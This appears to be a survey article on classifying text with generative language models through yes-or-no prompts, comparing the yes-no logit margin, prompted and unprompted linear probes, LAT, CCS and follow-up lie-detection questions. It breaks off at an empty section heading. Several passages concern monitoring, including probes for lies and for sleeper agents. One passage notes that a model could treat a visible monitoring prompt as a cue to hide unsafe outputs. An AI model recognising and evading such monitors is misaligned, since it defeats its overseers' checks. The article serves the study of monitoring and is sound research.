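# Probing generative language models with yes-or-no prompts: methods and validity

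## What a generative model computes when it is asked a yes-or-no question

A generative language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The easiest way to use such a model as a classifier is to ask it a question. For example, to find out whether the passage "Bob punches Joe" contains violence, someone can put it into a prompt, add "Does the passage contain violence?", request a Yes or a No, and treat the reply as a label. Tillman and Mossing (2025) used this passage to illustrate their prompts in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, which compares several ways of monitoring text with a version of GPT-4o.

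A prompt like this one, which asks a generative model to put an item into one of a few classes, is a classification prompt. Before the model writes Yes or No, it computes millions of internal numbers and then a score for each possible next word. Anyone who runs the model themselves can inspect all of these. A readout is any procedure that turns the answer, the scores or the internal numbers into a classification. Companies want readouts for moderation and for catching a model's false answers. Researchers also want them because a readout taken from inside a model seems to show how the model itself interprets the passage, though it is unclear whether it does. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from preprints on small models whose weights anyone can download.

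### From the passage to the next token

The software that runs a chat model wraps the question in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where the user's turn starts and stops and where the assistant's begins. In the version that Tillman and Mossing used for most of their results, the user's turn contains the passage, a tag that closes it, and then an instruction to evaluate whether the preceding text contains violence and to answer Yes or No. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model should then reply with one word.

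Next the software cuts the whole string into tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each one in a table that it acquired in training. What follows is a long series of additions. Write h(i, l) for the vector at token i after layer l, with h(i, 0) for the vector from the table. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the work of one layer as two updates, which come to this if one leaves out some rescaling:

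h′ = h(i, l−1) + attention(h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1))

h(i, l) = h′ + feedforward(h′)

The attention step collects information from other positions by taking a weighted sum over the token itself and the tokens before it, with weights that depend on their vectors. The feed-forward step then works on each position separately. The vector h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i at layer l. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 hidden states, or about 6.5 million numbers.

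Attention in these models lets a position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the hidden states over "Bob punches Joe" cannot contain anything about a question that comes afterwards. Replacing "violence" in the question with "harassment" leaves those states unchanged. Tillman and Mossing use this to save computation by processing a passage once and then running only the short question for each category they monitor. The saving is lost if the prompt also names the category before the passage, because the states over the passage can then depend on the category. As Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*, any information in the passage that bears on the answer must move by attention to positions after the passage. The last prompt token is the only position that can draw on the entire prompt.

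To produce the first token of its answer, the model multiplies the final hidden state of the last prompt token by an output matrix, which has one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these values over the whole vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding picks the one with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

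The architecture guarantees only a score for each possible next token. No step in this chain is dedicated to deciding whether there is violence, though the layers may well do something that amounts to making that decision.

### The yes-no margin

Two of the logits matter for the classification, and the yes-no margin is their difference:

m = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Yes has a logit of 12.1 and No a logit of 11.4. Then m = 0.7. If the decoding rule may choose only between these two tokens, the chance of Yes is

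exp(12.1) / (exp(12.1) + exp(11.4)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)) ≈ 0.67

The function 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) is the sigmoid, which is used again below. At m = 0 the chance is 50%, so the sign of the margin determines the greedy answer, and the size of the margin shows how far the answer was from changing. The 67% describes the next token. Interpreting it as a 67% probability that the passage is violent would require checking that about two thirds of the passages with this score are violent.

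The margin compares only the two answer tokens, so a model that replies freely may produce neither. If the token "The" has a logit of 13.0 in the same example, the margin is still 0.7, but under greedy decoding the model begins a sentence about the passage and may never produce a Yes or a No. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a similar case in a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Of the model's 1,200 free replies, 113 contained neither answer word, although the margin can be computed for all 1,200 prompts.

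Villuri and colleagues also write the margin in a form that makes its nature plainer. Let u be the output weights for Yes minus the output weights for No, and let h be the final hidden state at the last prompt token. Then

m = u·h

that is, multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. The vector u belongs to the model and does not change from one prompt to the next. It is the same for violence in a passage, for the capital of France and for whether the user should bring an umbrella. So if the margin is to track violence on this occasion, the layers below must have arranged the hidden state so that its component along u depends on violence, and it is the prompt that has to bring this about.

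### What instruction tuning changes

A base model, one fresh from pretraining, has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a question about a passage, it may well continue with an answer, but it may also continue with a second question, as a school worksheet would. Instruction tuning trains the model further on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Wei and Bosma (2021) introduced the term in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They rewrote more than 60 language datasets as plain instructions, trained a 137-billion-parameter model on them, and tested it on kinds of task not included in this training. With no worked examples in either model's prompt, it did better than GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets.

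The training objective hardly changes. The model still learns to give high probability to each token of the response, given the instruction and the response so far (*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, 2025). Developers usually add a stage in which people or other models compare responses, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind. Together, these stages are called post-training. They can make a model much more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human judges preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had gone through both stages to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

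Post-training seems to leave much of the base model intact. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the direction in the hidden states that separates true from false statements stays similar after post-training, whereas the direction connected with refusing a request does not. Laubrock's results suggest that post-training mainly changes how the model turns what it represents into an answer, and that this can make answers better or worse. Across six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, post-training on average made the answers worse at telling German texts by people from German texts by AI systems. For statements with a negation in them ("The city of Bokaro is not in China"), it corrected the answers of several models, although the truth of the statements was easy to recover from the hidden states all along. This is one preprint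 on small models, and outsiders cannot rerun the authorship part because its texts are confidential. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that follows instructions well also reports well on what it has computed.

A chat model answering a yes-or-no question differs from a classifier trained for the task. Someone who builds a violence classifier collects passages, has people label them under a written rubric, and adjusts the network until its output matches the labels. The network has one output per class, used only for that purpose. When a chat model answers the same question, the word "violence" in the prompt takes the place of the rubric. The labelled passages would have settled whether the trained classifier counts a boxing match or a threat as violence, but the chat model relies on whatever its general training associated with the word. No one has adjusted the point m = 0 to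 fall between the violent passages and the peaceful ones, either. Trained classifiers remain hard to beat where labels exist. Tillman and Mossing remark, anecdotally and not as a measured result, that a much smaller moderation model, trained on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded the best methods they tried with GPT-4o.

### Linear probes

There is a way between the two: leave the generative model as it is and train a very small classifier on its hidden states. A linear probe computes

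p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is a hidden state at a chosen layer and token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the probe's estimate that the passage belongs to the positive class. To train it, one runs the model over labelled passages, stores a hidden state for each, and chooses w and b so that p comes out high for the violent passages and low for the others. This is ordinary logistic regression. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. (One can record the states while the model processes the passage alone or after adding a classification prompt, a choice that turns out to matter.)

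The formula has the same form as the one for the margin. If the decoding rule allows only Yes and No, the probability of Yes is sigmoid(u·h). This is a linear probe on the final hidden state with b = 0 and weights that were not fitted to the task. A trained probe instead learns its weights from labels supplied by a person.

With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can split any 4,097 passages perfectly into any two groups, even randomly chosen ones, unless the states happen to be affinely dependent. A perfect score on the training passages is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real distinction, and it has to be tested on passages it was not trained on. Tillman and Mossing held back a fifth of their data for this. In a second dataset, of factual questions with several answers each, they also kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split, so that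 the probe could not score higher by recognising a question from training.

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is often misleading. The held-out set for violence contained 222 violent passages and 300 others, so a readout that always says No is right 57% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the cut-off. Suppose three violent passages have margins of 3.1, 2.4 and 0.9, and three peaceful ones have 1.8, 0.6 and 0.2. All six margins are positive, so the answer is Yes every time and accuracy is 50%, even though the order is nearly right. AUROC measures only the order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Here the violent passage has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.9 against 1.8), so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect order, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the scores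 rank the cases backwards. Because AUROC can be high even when the model's actual answers never vary, a careful study reports both scores.

### Decodable and used

If a probe does well on held-out passages, the property is decodable from the hidden states. This is a finding about the model, at least when the same probe fails on an untrained network. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this check in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using Llama-3.1-8B and true and false statements about animals. Logistic regression on the trained model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 1.0. The same procedure gave 0.50 after they replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

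A probe may predict a property from a model's hidden states even if the model does not use that property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that this is possible because the probe is trained after the model, and its success is a correlation between hidden states and labels that does not involve the model's output. The survey cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the hidden states.

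The hidden state over "punches" after the last layer cannot influence the answer, because there is no later layer in which the last prompt token could attend to it. Overwriting it with zeros would leave the logits of Yes and No unchanged. Yet a probe could quite possibly tell from it that the passage is violent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes nearly the same situation, and its converse, in image models that count objects. In the final layers, the states over the objects predicted the count well, but swapping them for states from another image had little effect on the output. In the middle layers, the states over the objects did affect the output, though a probe could recover the count from them only weakly.

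With the yes-no margin the doubt falls in a different place. The model certainly uses the margin in a forced choice, since its sign picks the word. What is open is what the margin depends on. It might depend on violence, or on the presence of a verb like "punches" in any sense whatever, or on a general lean towards Yes that this prompt happens to bring out. A trained probe has the opposite strength and the opposite weakness, because its labels tie it to violence, at least on passages like those it was trained on, while its link to anything the model does remains to be shown. (A probe may latch on to the verb as well, and researchers have devised control tasks to catch some failures of that kind.)

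Suppose that a readout under a classification prompt gives "yes" for "Bob punches Joe", and that the same readout does well on hundreds of new passages. The passage is very probably violent, but any good classifier could have shown that. It is less clear what the "yes" shows about the model. It could show that the model's hidden states contain enough information to distinguish violent passages from non-violent ones, that the model was about to write "Yes", or that it had reached a decision about the passage on which its behaviour depends.

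## How a classification is read from a prompted model

Researchers use "prompting" for two different ways of classifying text with a generative model. In the first, they prompt the model instead of training a probe, and the model's own answer is the classification. In the second, they prompt the model with a question about the passage, then apply a trained classifier to the resulting hidden states. The two are easy to confuse because their names in the literature are so similar. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt-based probing" for asking a model to fill in a blank, without a trained classifier, whereas Tillman and Mossing's "prompted probing" always includes one.

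A prompt can replace the probe, in which case the classification is the model's own output and nobody has to supply labels. If a probe is still applied after the prompt, a person's labels determine what the probe measures, and the prompt only changes the hidden states it takes as input.

### From filling in blanks to replacing the probe

Researchers have used prompts in place of trained probes since at least 2019, when *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* introduced LAMA, a test that turns facts into sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of France is _". The model ranks all the words in a fixed list of candidates, and its score depends on how high it ranks "Paris". The paper calls this a probe although no one trains a classifier, which is probably partly why the word now has two meanings. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023), a survey, counts prompt-based probing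 among the most popular ways to test what a model knows.

A wrong answer in such a test is hard to interpret, because the model might have completed a differently worded sentence correctly. *KnowledgeVIS* (2024) explains that the score is therefore a lower bound on the model's knowledge, and briefly reviews attempts to raise that bound. LPAQA collected alternative wordings by mining text and by paraphrasing. AutoPrompt then searched automatically for individual tokens to put into a template, and OptiPrompt replaced the tokens with freely adjustable vectors.

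*AutoPrompt* (2020) also argued that prompts should replace probes. A probing classifier has its own weights, so it can learn a task that the language model has not learned, in which case its high accuracy is a false positive. A prompt adds no weights, so it seems to avoid this problem unless someone optimises it on labelled examples. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) warns that an optimised prompt may simply fit the distribution of answers in the test.

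Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran into this difficulty in *Probing via Prompting*. They wanted to replace the trained classifier entirely, and tested their approach on five linguistic labelling tasks, such as naming a word's part of speech or recognising that "Disney" is an organisation. For each item, they wrote out the sentence, a separator, the word or phrase to classify and an end marker. GPT-2, a base model with 117 million parameters, then predicted the next token, and they took the class whose token had the highest probability as the prediction. They had added these class tokens to the vocabulary with random output weights that stayed fixed. GPT-2 had never learned to use these weights, so something had to push its hidden state towards the random weights of the correct class.

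Plain English instructions could not get GPT-2, at least, to do the classification. So Li and colleagues put a prefix of up to 200 artificial tokens before each item and fitted the tokens' vectors to labelled data. They acknowledge that a fitted prefix might learn the task by itself, and their checks gave conflicting evidence on whether it did. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the prefix was no better at recognising named entities than always choosing the most common class (15.9%), while logistic regression reached 29.8%. That suggests the prefix learns little on its own. But when they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used the trained GPT-2, the prefix scored 74% on these meaningless labels, against 49% for logistic regression. With random weights it scored only 8% on the same labels, so the prefix seems to need a trained model, but with one it can learn arbitrary labels.

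Instruction-tuned models respond to ordinary questions, so they do not need a fitted prefix. This made it practical again to use prompts instead of a probe, and natural to ask the model a question first and train the probe afterwards.

### Reading the answer

The simplest method is to read the answer the model generates. If the model replies "Yes" when asked whether "Bob punches Joe" is violent, the passage gets the label "violent". This method needs no labeled examples or access to the model's internals, so it also works with models available only through a website or a paid API. It requires one pass over the prompt and a further step for each token of the reply. Letting the model reason in writing before it answers can improve the answer on hard tasks, but takes more computation.

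The user can also put worked examples into the prompt, a technique called in-context learning. Tillman and Mossing put 1 to 32 labelled passages before the one to be classified, using the same template for each and filling in the correct answer. Unlike prompting without examples, this requires a few labels, and it makes the prompt much longer.

Reading a classification from a generated answer assumes that the model's use of "violence" roughly matches that of the person who wrote the prompt, that the reply contains an answer word such as "yes" or "no", and that the answer reflects what the model computed about the passage. The reply also does not show how close the model was to giving the other answer.

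A forced choice avoids the problem of missing answer words and gives a graded score, the yes-no margin. A script computes the margin after one pass over the prompt, so the model doesn't have to generate a reply. In the earlier invented example, the margin is 0.7, so "Bob punches Joe" counts as violent. The operator needs access to the logits but still doesn't need labels. Tillman and Mossing use this margin to represent the prompted model's own output.

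Researchers have to decide which tokens count as each answer. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front may be separate tokens, and if only one is counted, a model that divides its probability among them looks less certain than it is. Amini and Ciaramita (2023), in *In-Context Probing*, mention this competition between surface forms as one reason to distrust decoded labels. When a label consists of several tokens, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, average the log probability over all of them. A prompt can also offer more than two answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, have a model rate the truthfulness of an answer with one of seven expressions, assign the expressions evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, and average these values weighted by the expressions' probabilities.

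The cut-off is a weaker point, since no one has adjusted the zero of the margin to the task. How far the margins as a group lie from zero is the threshold offset, and there are ways to correct for it without labels. Burns and colleagues classify a case as positive only if

logit(Yes) > logit(No) + γ

with γ set so that half of all predictions come out positive. Take the six passages from the AUROC example, with margins of 3.1, 2.4 and 0.9 for the violent ones and 1.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for the peaceful ones. Any γ between 0.9 and 1.8 splits the group in half and raises the number of correct labels from three to four. The correction assumes that about half of the cases really are positive, which Burns and colleagues had arranged in their datasets. In a stream of messages where one in a hundred is violent, it would flag fifty. It also makes each label depend on the other passages in the batch: with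 γ at 1.35, "Bob punches Joe" and its margin of 0.7 would become a No.

Amini and Ciaramita describe a correction, devised by Zhao and colleagues, that needs no batch. It divides each answer's probability by that answer's probability under an empty prompt, which is the same prompt without the passage. For two answers, taking logarithms shows that this is equivalent to setting γ to the empty prompt's margin. If that margin is 0.4, the margin for "Bob punches Joe" falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and the answer stays Yes. The correction assumes that the model has the same bias towards Yes or No with an empty prompt as with a full one.

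### A question followed by a probe

A prompted probe uses the same kind of prompt but not the logits. It is a linear probe trained on hidden states from the last prompt token, after the model has processed both the passage and the question. For "Bob punches Joe", suppose the fitted weights give w·h + b = 2.2. The sigmoid of 2.2 is 0.90, so the probe's estimated probability of violence is 90%. The probe could give this result even if the model were about to write "No", because the probe's weights are fitted to the labels.

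Tillman and Mossing tested two templates. The prefix-plus-suffix template names the category both before and after the passage. For violence, for example, the user's turn opens with a request to evaluate whether the following passage contains violence and to answer "Yes" or "No". The passage follows between opening and closing tags, then the question "Does the passage contain violence?", then the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The suffix-only template omits everything before the passage and puts the request after it.

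Many of their passages were conversations with a chatbot. They rewrote each conversation as plain text inside a single user message, with "User:" and "Assistant:" as ordinary words, so that the model could treat it as material to judge rather than a conversation to continue.

Only the suffix-only template lets several categories share one pass over the passage, and the saving can be large. Suppose that an operator wants to check a 500-token passage for ten categories, and that the text specific to each category takes 40 tokens. With prefix-plus-suffix prompts the model has to process all 540 tokens ten times, or 5,400 in total. With suffix-only prompts the total is much smaller:

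500 + 10 × 40 = 900 tokens

If the passage is a conversation the model has just taken part in, an unprompted probe avoids processing even these 900 tokens, because the model computed the necessary hidden states while replying. The prompted versions need a new pass over the rewritten text. Tillman and Mossing used the suffix-only template for nearly all their probe results because naming the category in advance helped only a little more.

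Training the probe requires labelled passages from both classes and a choice of layer. Tillman and Mossing always trained on equal numbers from each class, and in their model the best layer was about three quarters of the way from input to output. The pass that produces the probe's score also produces the yes-no margin, so they trained a second classifier on both.

The probe learns from labels with or without a question, but Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question helps by making the model gather what it has computed about violence across the passage into the last token, where the probe can read it. They also suggest that some information may be implicit in the weights and absent from the hidden states until a prompt elicits it. For example, a model processing a factual answer may not compute whether the answer is correct until it is asked, in which case only a prompted probe could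 recover that judgement.

The same feature has a drawback, which they also discuss. The prompt is recognisably a monitoring prompt, so a model whose training had rewarded it for hiding unsafe outputs might take it as a signal to start hiding them. A probe that works without an extra prompt gives no such signal. They do not think this is a problem yet, but their evidence comes from settings without strong pressure on the model to collude.

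Amini and Ciaramita had proposed a close relative two years earlier under the name in-context probing. They blamed much of the instability of prompted answers on the need to put a prediction into words, and so they skipped that step. Their prompt consists of an instruction and the text to classify, with no worked examples. The model is one of the FLAN-T5 family, which has a separate encoder for reading its input, and their basic probe adds up the encoder's final hidden states over all the tokens:

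score of class k = w_k·(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N) + b_k

Here r_i is the hidden state of token i, each class k has its own weights w_k and b_k, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. This works for any number of classes. One task was to determine whether a piece of evidence supports a climate claim, refutes it or does neither. A second version of the probe computes a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the hidden state of the word "instruction".

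This method differs from a prompted probe on a chatbot because it uses an encoder, in which every token can attend to tokens on both sides. The states over the passage therefore depend on the instruction even when the instruction comes last, so they can't be computed once and reused with different instructions. The method needs relatively few labels. Forty were enough to compete with in-context learning, and about 170 gave the best results on average. Like the prompted probe, it assumes that a reasonable instruction gets the relevant information into the hidden states in a form that a linear classifier can use.

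### Finding a direction without labels

Linear artificial tomography (LAT), a method from Zou and colleagues, classifies text from a prompted model's hidden states with few labels or none. The template asks for an amount and stops before the answer: 'Consider the amount of violence in the following, "Bob punches Joe"; the amount of violence is'. A script stores the hidden state of the last token, and does the same for a small set of other passages, typically between 5 and 128. It then arranges the states in pairs, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and runs a principal component analysis on the differences to find the direction v along which they vary most. The score of a new passage is v·h, where h is its last token's hidden state.

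An invented example with hidden states of just two numbers shows how this can work:

| Passage | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Bob punches Joe | (5, 2) |
| Bob thanks Joe | (1, 2) |
| Ann kicks Max | (4, 1) |
| Ann greets Max | (0, 1) |

The two sentences about Bob form one pair, and the two about Ann form another. Without labels, the order of subtraction within each pair is arbitrary, so the differences might be (4, 0) and (−4, 0). They vary only in the first number, so v is (1, 0), and the scores are 5 for "Bob punches Joe", 4 for the kick, 1 for the thanks and 0 for the greeting. The two violent sentences score highest, even though the method used no labels.

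However, the direction (−1, 0) fits the differences equally well, and it would rank "Bob punches Joe" last. Choosing the sign requires information from outside the method. Zou and colleagues found the direction from unlabelled examples, then used labels to choose its sign and the layer. Tillman and Mossing reproduced the method with their own yes-or-no template and the differences between all pairs of training passages. They also used the training labels to choose the sign.

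LAT relies on the concept in the prompt being the main thing that varies across the pairs. In the example it is, because the sentences in each pair differ only in the verb. If the pairs mixed English with German and the language shifted the second number by 10, v would mostly reflect the difference in language. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend pairs that are alike except for the concept. They also think the template helps, because it can bring out the concept even in unlabelled passages that nobody chose to illustrate it. Without the template, even striking passages may not be enough.

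For "functions" such as honesty, the template asks no question about a passage. The model receives the same instruction and response under two prompts, one that calls for honesty and one for comparison, and the script collects the difference between the model's two states at each token of the response. The script then reverses the sign of every other difference before running principal component analysis. The analysis usually subtracts the mean first, which would remove much of the signal if all the differences pointed the same way.

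The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes LAT more loosely, allowing either principal component analysis or an ordinary supervised probe as the last step. The version with a supervised probe is hard to distinguish from prompted probing, which Tillman and Mossing call a simplified, supervised variant of LAT.

In contrast-consistent search (CCS), Burns and colleagues write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For the example, both texts ask whether "Bob punches Joe" contains violence, but one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model only processes these texts, and the method does not use the answer it would have generated. A script stores the hidden state at the end of each text. A probe of the usual form, sigmoid(w·h + b), then converts the two states into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability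 that the "No" text is true.

No one tells the probe which text is true. But exactly one of them must be, and this gives the training something to work towards. For each question the loss is

L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

and the procedure adjusts w and b to make the average of L over all questions as small as possible. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0.

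| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both terms are needed because a probe could satisfy the first alone by outputting 0.5 for every text, and the second alone by outputting 0 for every text. Together they push the probe toward a high value for one text in each pair and a low value for the other. The final score is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 for the third row.

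A probe could reach zero loss by using only the last word, giving every "Yes" text a 1 and every "No" text a 0. It would then have learned only to tell "Yes" from "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract from each state the mean of its group ("Yes" or "No") before training. After that, w·h averages zero over each group, so no choice of w and b can put one whole group above the cut-off and the other below it.

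The loss is also the same if the probe gets every answer backwards, as the first two rows of the table show. Burns and colleagues report whichever of the two labellings is more accurate on the test set, which in effect uses labels to choose the sign, though they sketch a way to determine it without labels, from sentences joined by "and". A more serious limit is that other properties can also satisfy the constraint. If a probe called the "Yes" text true for every German passage and the "No" text true for every English one, its loss would be zero, but it would be detecting language. CCS thus relies on truth being the most prominent pattern left after the means are removed, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this need not hold.

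The negation in CCS is a negative answer to one and the same question. It does not test what happens when the sentence itself becomes negative. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, add that test. They take pairs of opposed statements, one harmful and one safe, follow each with "Yes" and with "No", and so get four probabilities for every pair. From these they compute, among other things, a contradiction index:

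CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

If a probe gives 0.85 to the safe statement with "Yes" and 0.88 to its opposite with "Yes", and the "No" versions get the remaining 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.77. If the two "Yes" scores are 0.92 and 0.14, the index is 0.20. A high value shows that the probe accepts both of two incompatible statements or rejects both. A control replaces the word "not" with a meaningless "ttt" to test whether the probe responds to the negation or just to an extra word. The index can expose an incoherent direction, but a language detector that happened to be consistent would also get a low value.

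### Asking about the model's own message

All these procedures can classify text from any source, whereas a follow-up question concerns something the model has just written. Tillman and Mossing mention a version by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who wanted to detect deception and called it "probing follow-up question". *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a recent version in detail. A new user turn after the model's message asks whether the model lied in it and asks for only a yes or no. The probe is a linear classifier on the hidden state of one layer, trained on messages with known labels. Asking instead whether the model was being honest, or whether it was being truthful, gave slightly lower accuracy overall.

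The probe reads the hidden state at the answer token, one position after the last prompt token. By then the answer is part of the model's input. So unless the researcher supplies the same word every time, the hidden state encodes whether the answer was yes or no, and a probe could be quite accurate using that alone. It may also use information that the answer leaves out, but its accuracy does not show which it relies on.

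*Did you lie?* sets the cut-off by running the probe on responses from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies, and picking the value at which 1% of them count as lies. This makes sense when lies are rare, unlike a cut-off that flags half of all cases. It assumes that ordinary replies contain few lies and that the probe's scores are about as high in the conversations of interest as in Alpaca. The method as a whole also assumes that asking the question produces a usable signal of the lie even if the model denies it.

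Anthropic used a question about the model itself differently, as training material for a probe to detect sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a certain cue appears. Instead of a labelled set of harmful and harmless prompts, it trained the probe on a single pair of short exchanges. The user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" in both, and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Anthropic then scored other prompts with the probe to find those that would set off the bad behaviour.

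The table compares the seven procedures as their authors describe them. All but the first two require access to hidden states.

| Method | Source of the score | Labels | Computation for each text | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated answer | Yes or No in the reply | None, or a few worked examples | One pass and a step for each token of the reply | The model understands the category as intended and reports its judgement |
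| Forced choice | Logit of Yes minus logit of No | None; a better cut-off may need some | One pass | The margin depends on the property, and the cut-off suits the cases |
| Prompted probe | Trained classifier on the last prompt token | For every training passage | One pass; suffix-only prompts share most of it across categories | The question brings the property into the last state in linear form |
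| LAT | First principal component of differences between prompted states | Only for layer and sign | One pass | The concept is what varies most across the pairs |
| CCS | Direction that treats "Yes" and "No" texts as opposites | None for the direction; usually some for the sign | Two passes | Truth is the most prominent pattern that fits the constraint |
| In-context probing | Trained classifier on the encoder's states for all tokens | About 40 to 170 examples | One pass for each instruction | The instruction brings the property into the states in linear form |
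| Follow-up question | Trained classifier on the answer token | For every training message | A short addition to the conversation | The question leaves a trace of the lie, whatever the answer |

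## How the model's own answer compares with trained probes

Unlike reading the model's answer, training a probe requires labels and access to hidden states. Comparing their results helps show whether a probe is worth the extra effort. Tillman and Mossing made the most direct comparison in April 2025, using a single snapshot of GPT-4o. They scored the same held-out items with the yes-no margin, prompted probes and unprompted probes.

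### One model and four tasks

One task was to detect harassment and another was to detect violence, both in a set of 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. The held-out part contained 149 passages with harassment and 373 without. Another task was to separate favourable film reviews (871 in the test set) from unfavourable ones (835).

The remaining task concerned GPT-4o's own answers to factual questions from SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI compiled to be hard for GPT-4o. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question from the same snapshot and had a language model grade them against the answer key. They kept only the questions on which all five answers were right or all five were wrong. The test set had 1,013 correct answers and 1,017 incorrect ones.

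For each task, the paper plots AUROC against the number of positive training examples. The margin is a flat line because it uses no training examples. The paper gives hardly any of the values as numbers, so the order of the methods is clearer than how far apart they are.

Prompted probes needed less data than unprompted ones, and the gap was widest when labels were scarce. The margin was a strong baseline, but probes of every kind could outperform it with enough labels. On SimpleQA they did substantially better than the margin.

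Tillman and Mossing also got a good probe without putting a question in the prompt. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a list of about half a million features, nearly all of them zero. For each feature they took the highest value it reached anywhere in the passage, and they trained a probe on the thousand features that best separated the classes. With plenty of labels, this probe roughly matched the prompted one. They acknowledge that this weakens their suggestion that a question might elicit information that is otherwise only implicit in the model's weights. If such information mattered much, a method without a question should have performed worse no matter how many labels it had.

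The SimpleQA result is striking but hard to interpret, because the five answers to each question are all right or all wrong and so share the same label. A probe could do well by recognising the kind of question GPT-4o tends to get wrong, without assessing the answer. Using different questions for training and testing does not prevent this, because the probe can still learn what difficult questions have in common. Training a probe on the question alone would show how much of the lead this accounts for.

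They also used the moderation passages to test whether probes still work on unfamiliar material. In one test, they trained on English passages and scored passages in other languages. In the other, they trained on one format and scored another, single messages in one case and multi-turn conversations in the other, but the paper's text and figure caption disagree about which format was used for training. Two categories and two kinds of shift gave four cases. Among probes with the same score on familiar material, prompted probes did at least as well on the new material as unprompted last-token probes in all four cases, while autoencoder probes did worse than the unprompted ones in two. These curves don't show one advantage of the margin, which is that it has no training set for new material to differ from.

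A classifier trained on both the prompted probe's score and the margin did about as well as the better of the two alone. LAT, which finds its direction without labels, sometimes matched prompted probes when labels were few, but it did not beat the margin. Since LAT also needs the prompt, there was little reason to use it. Zou and colleagues had reported the opposite for Llama 2 chat models, and Tillman and Mossing suggest the difference may be because GPT-4o is better at answering.

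They probably underestimate how well the model's own answers perform, as they acknowledge. They put little effort into wording the prompts, used no reasoning model and did not let GPT-4o reason in writing before answering. Adding up to 32 worked examples did not help, and on the moderation tasks it tended to make the answers worse, perhaps because each passage ran to hundreds of tokens and made the prompt very long. They also did not fine-tune GPT-4o as a classifier, which people often do once they have labels.

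Balanced training sets may understate how well probes perform, since someone who monitors a real system usually has a few bad cases and many harmless ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and many more negative ones, 1,750 in a spam task and 340 in an honesty task. For the five best probes, average AUROC was about 0.05 higher than with balanced training. The benefit nearly vanished with 50 or more positive examples. Larger models often needed fewer positive examples, though not at every step up in size. The spam experiment cannot show whether probes beat the model's answer, because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the yes-no margin already classified correctly.

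### Earlier comparisons

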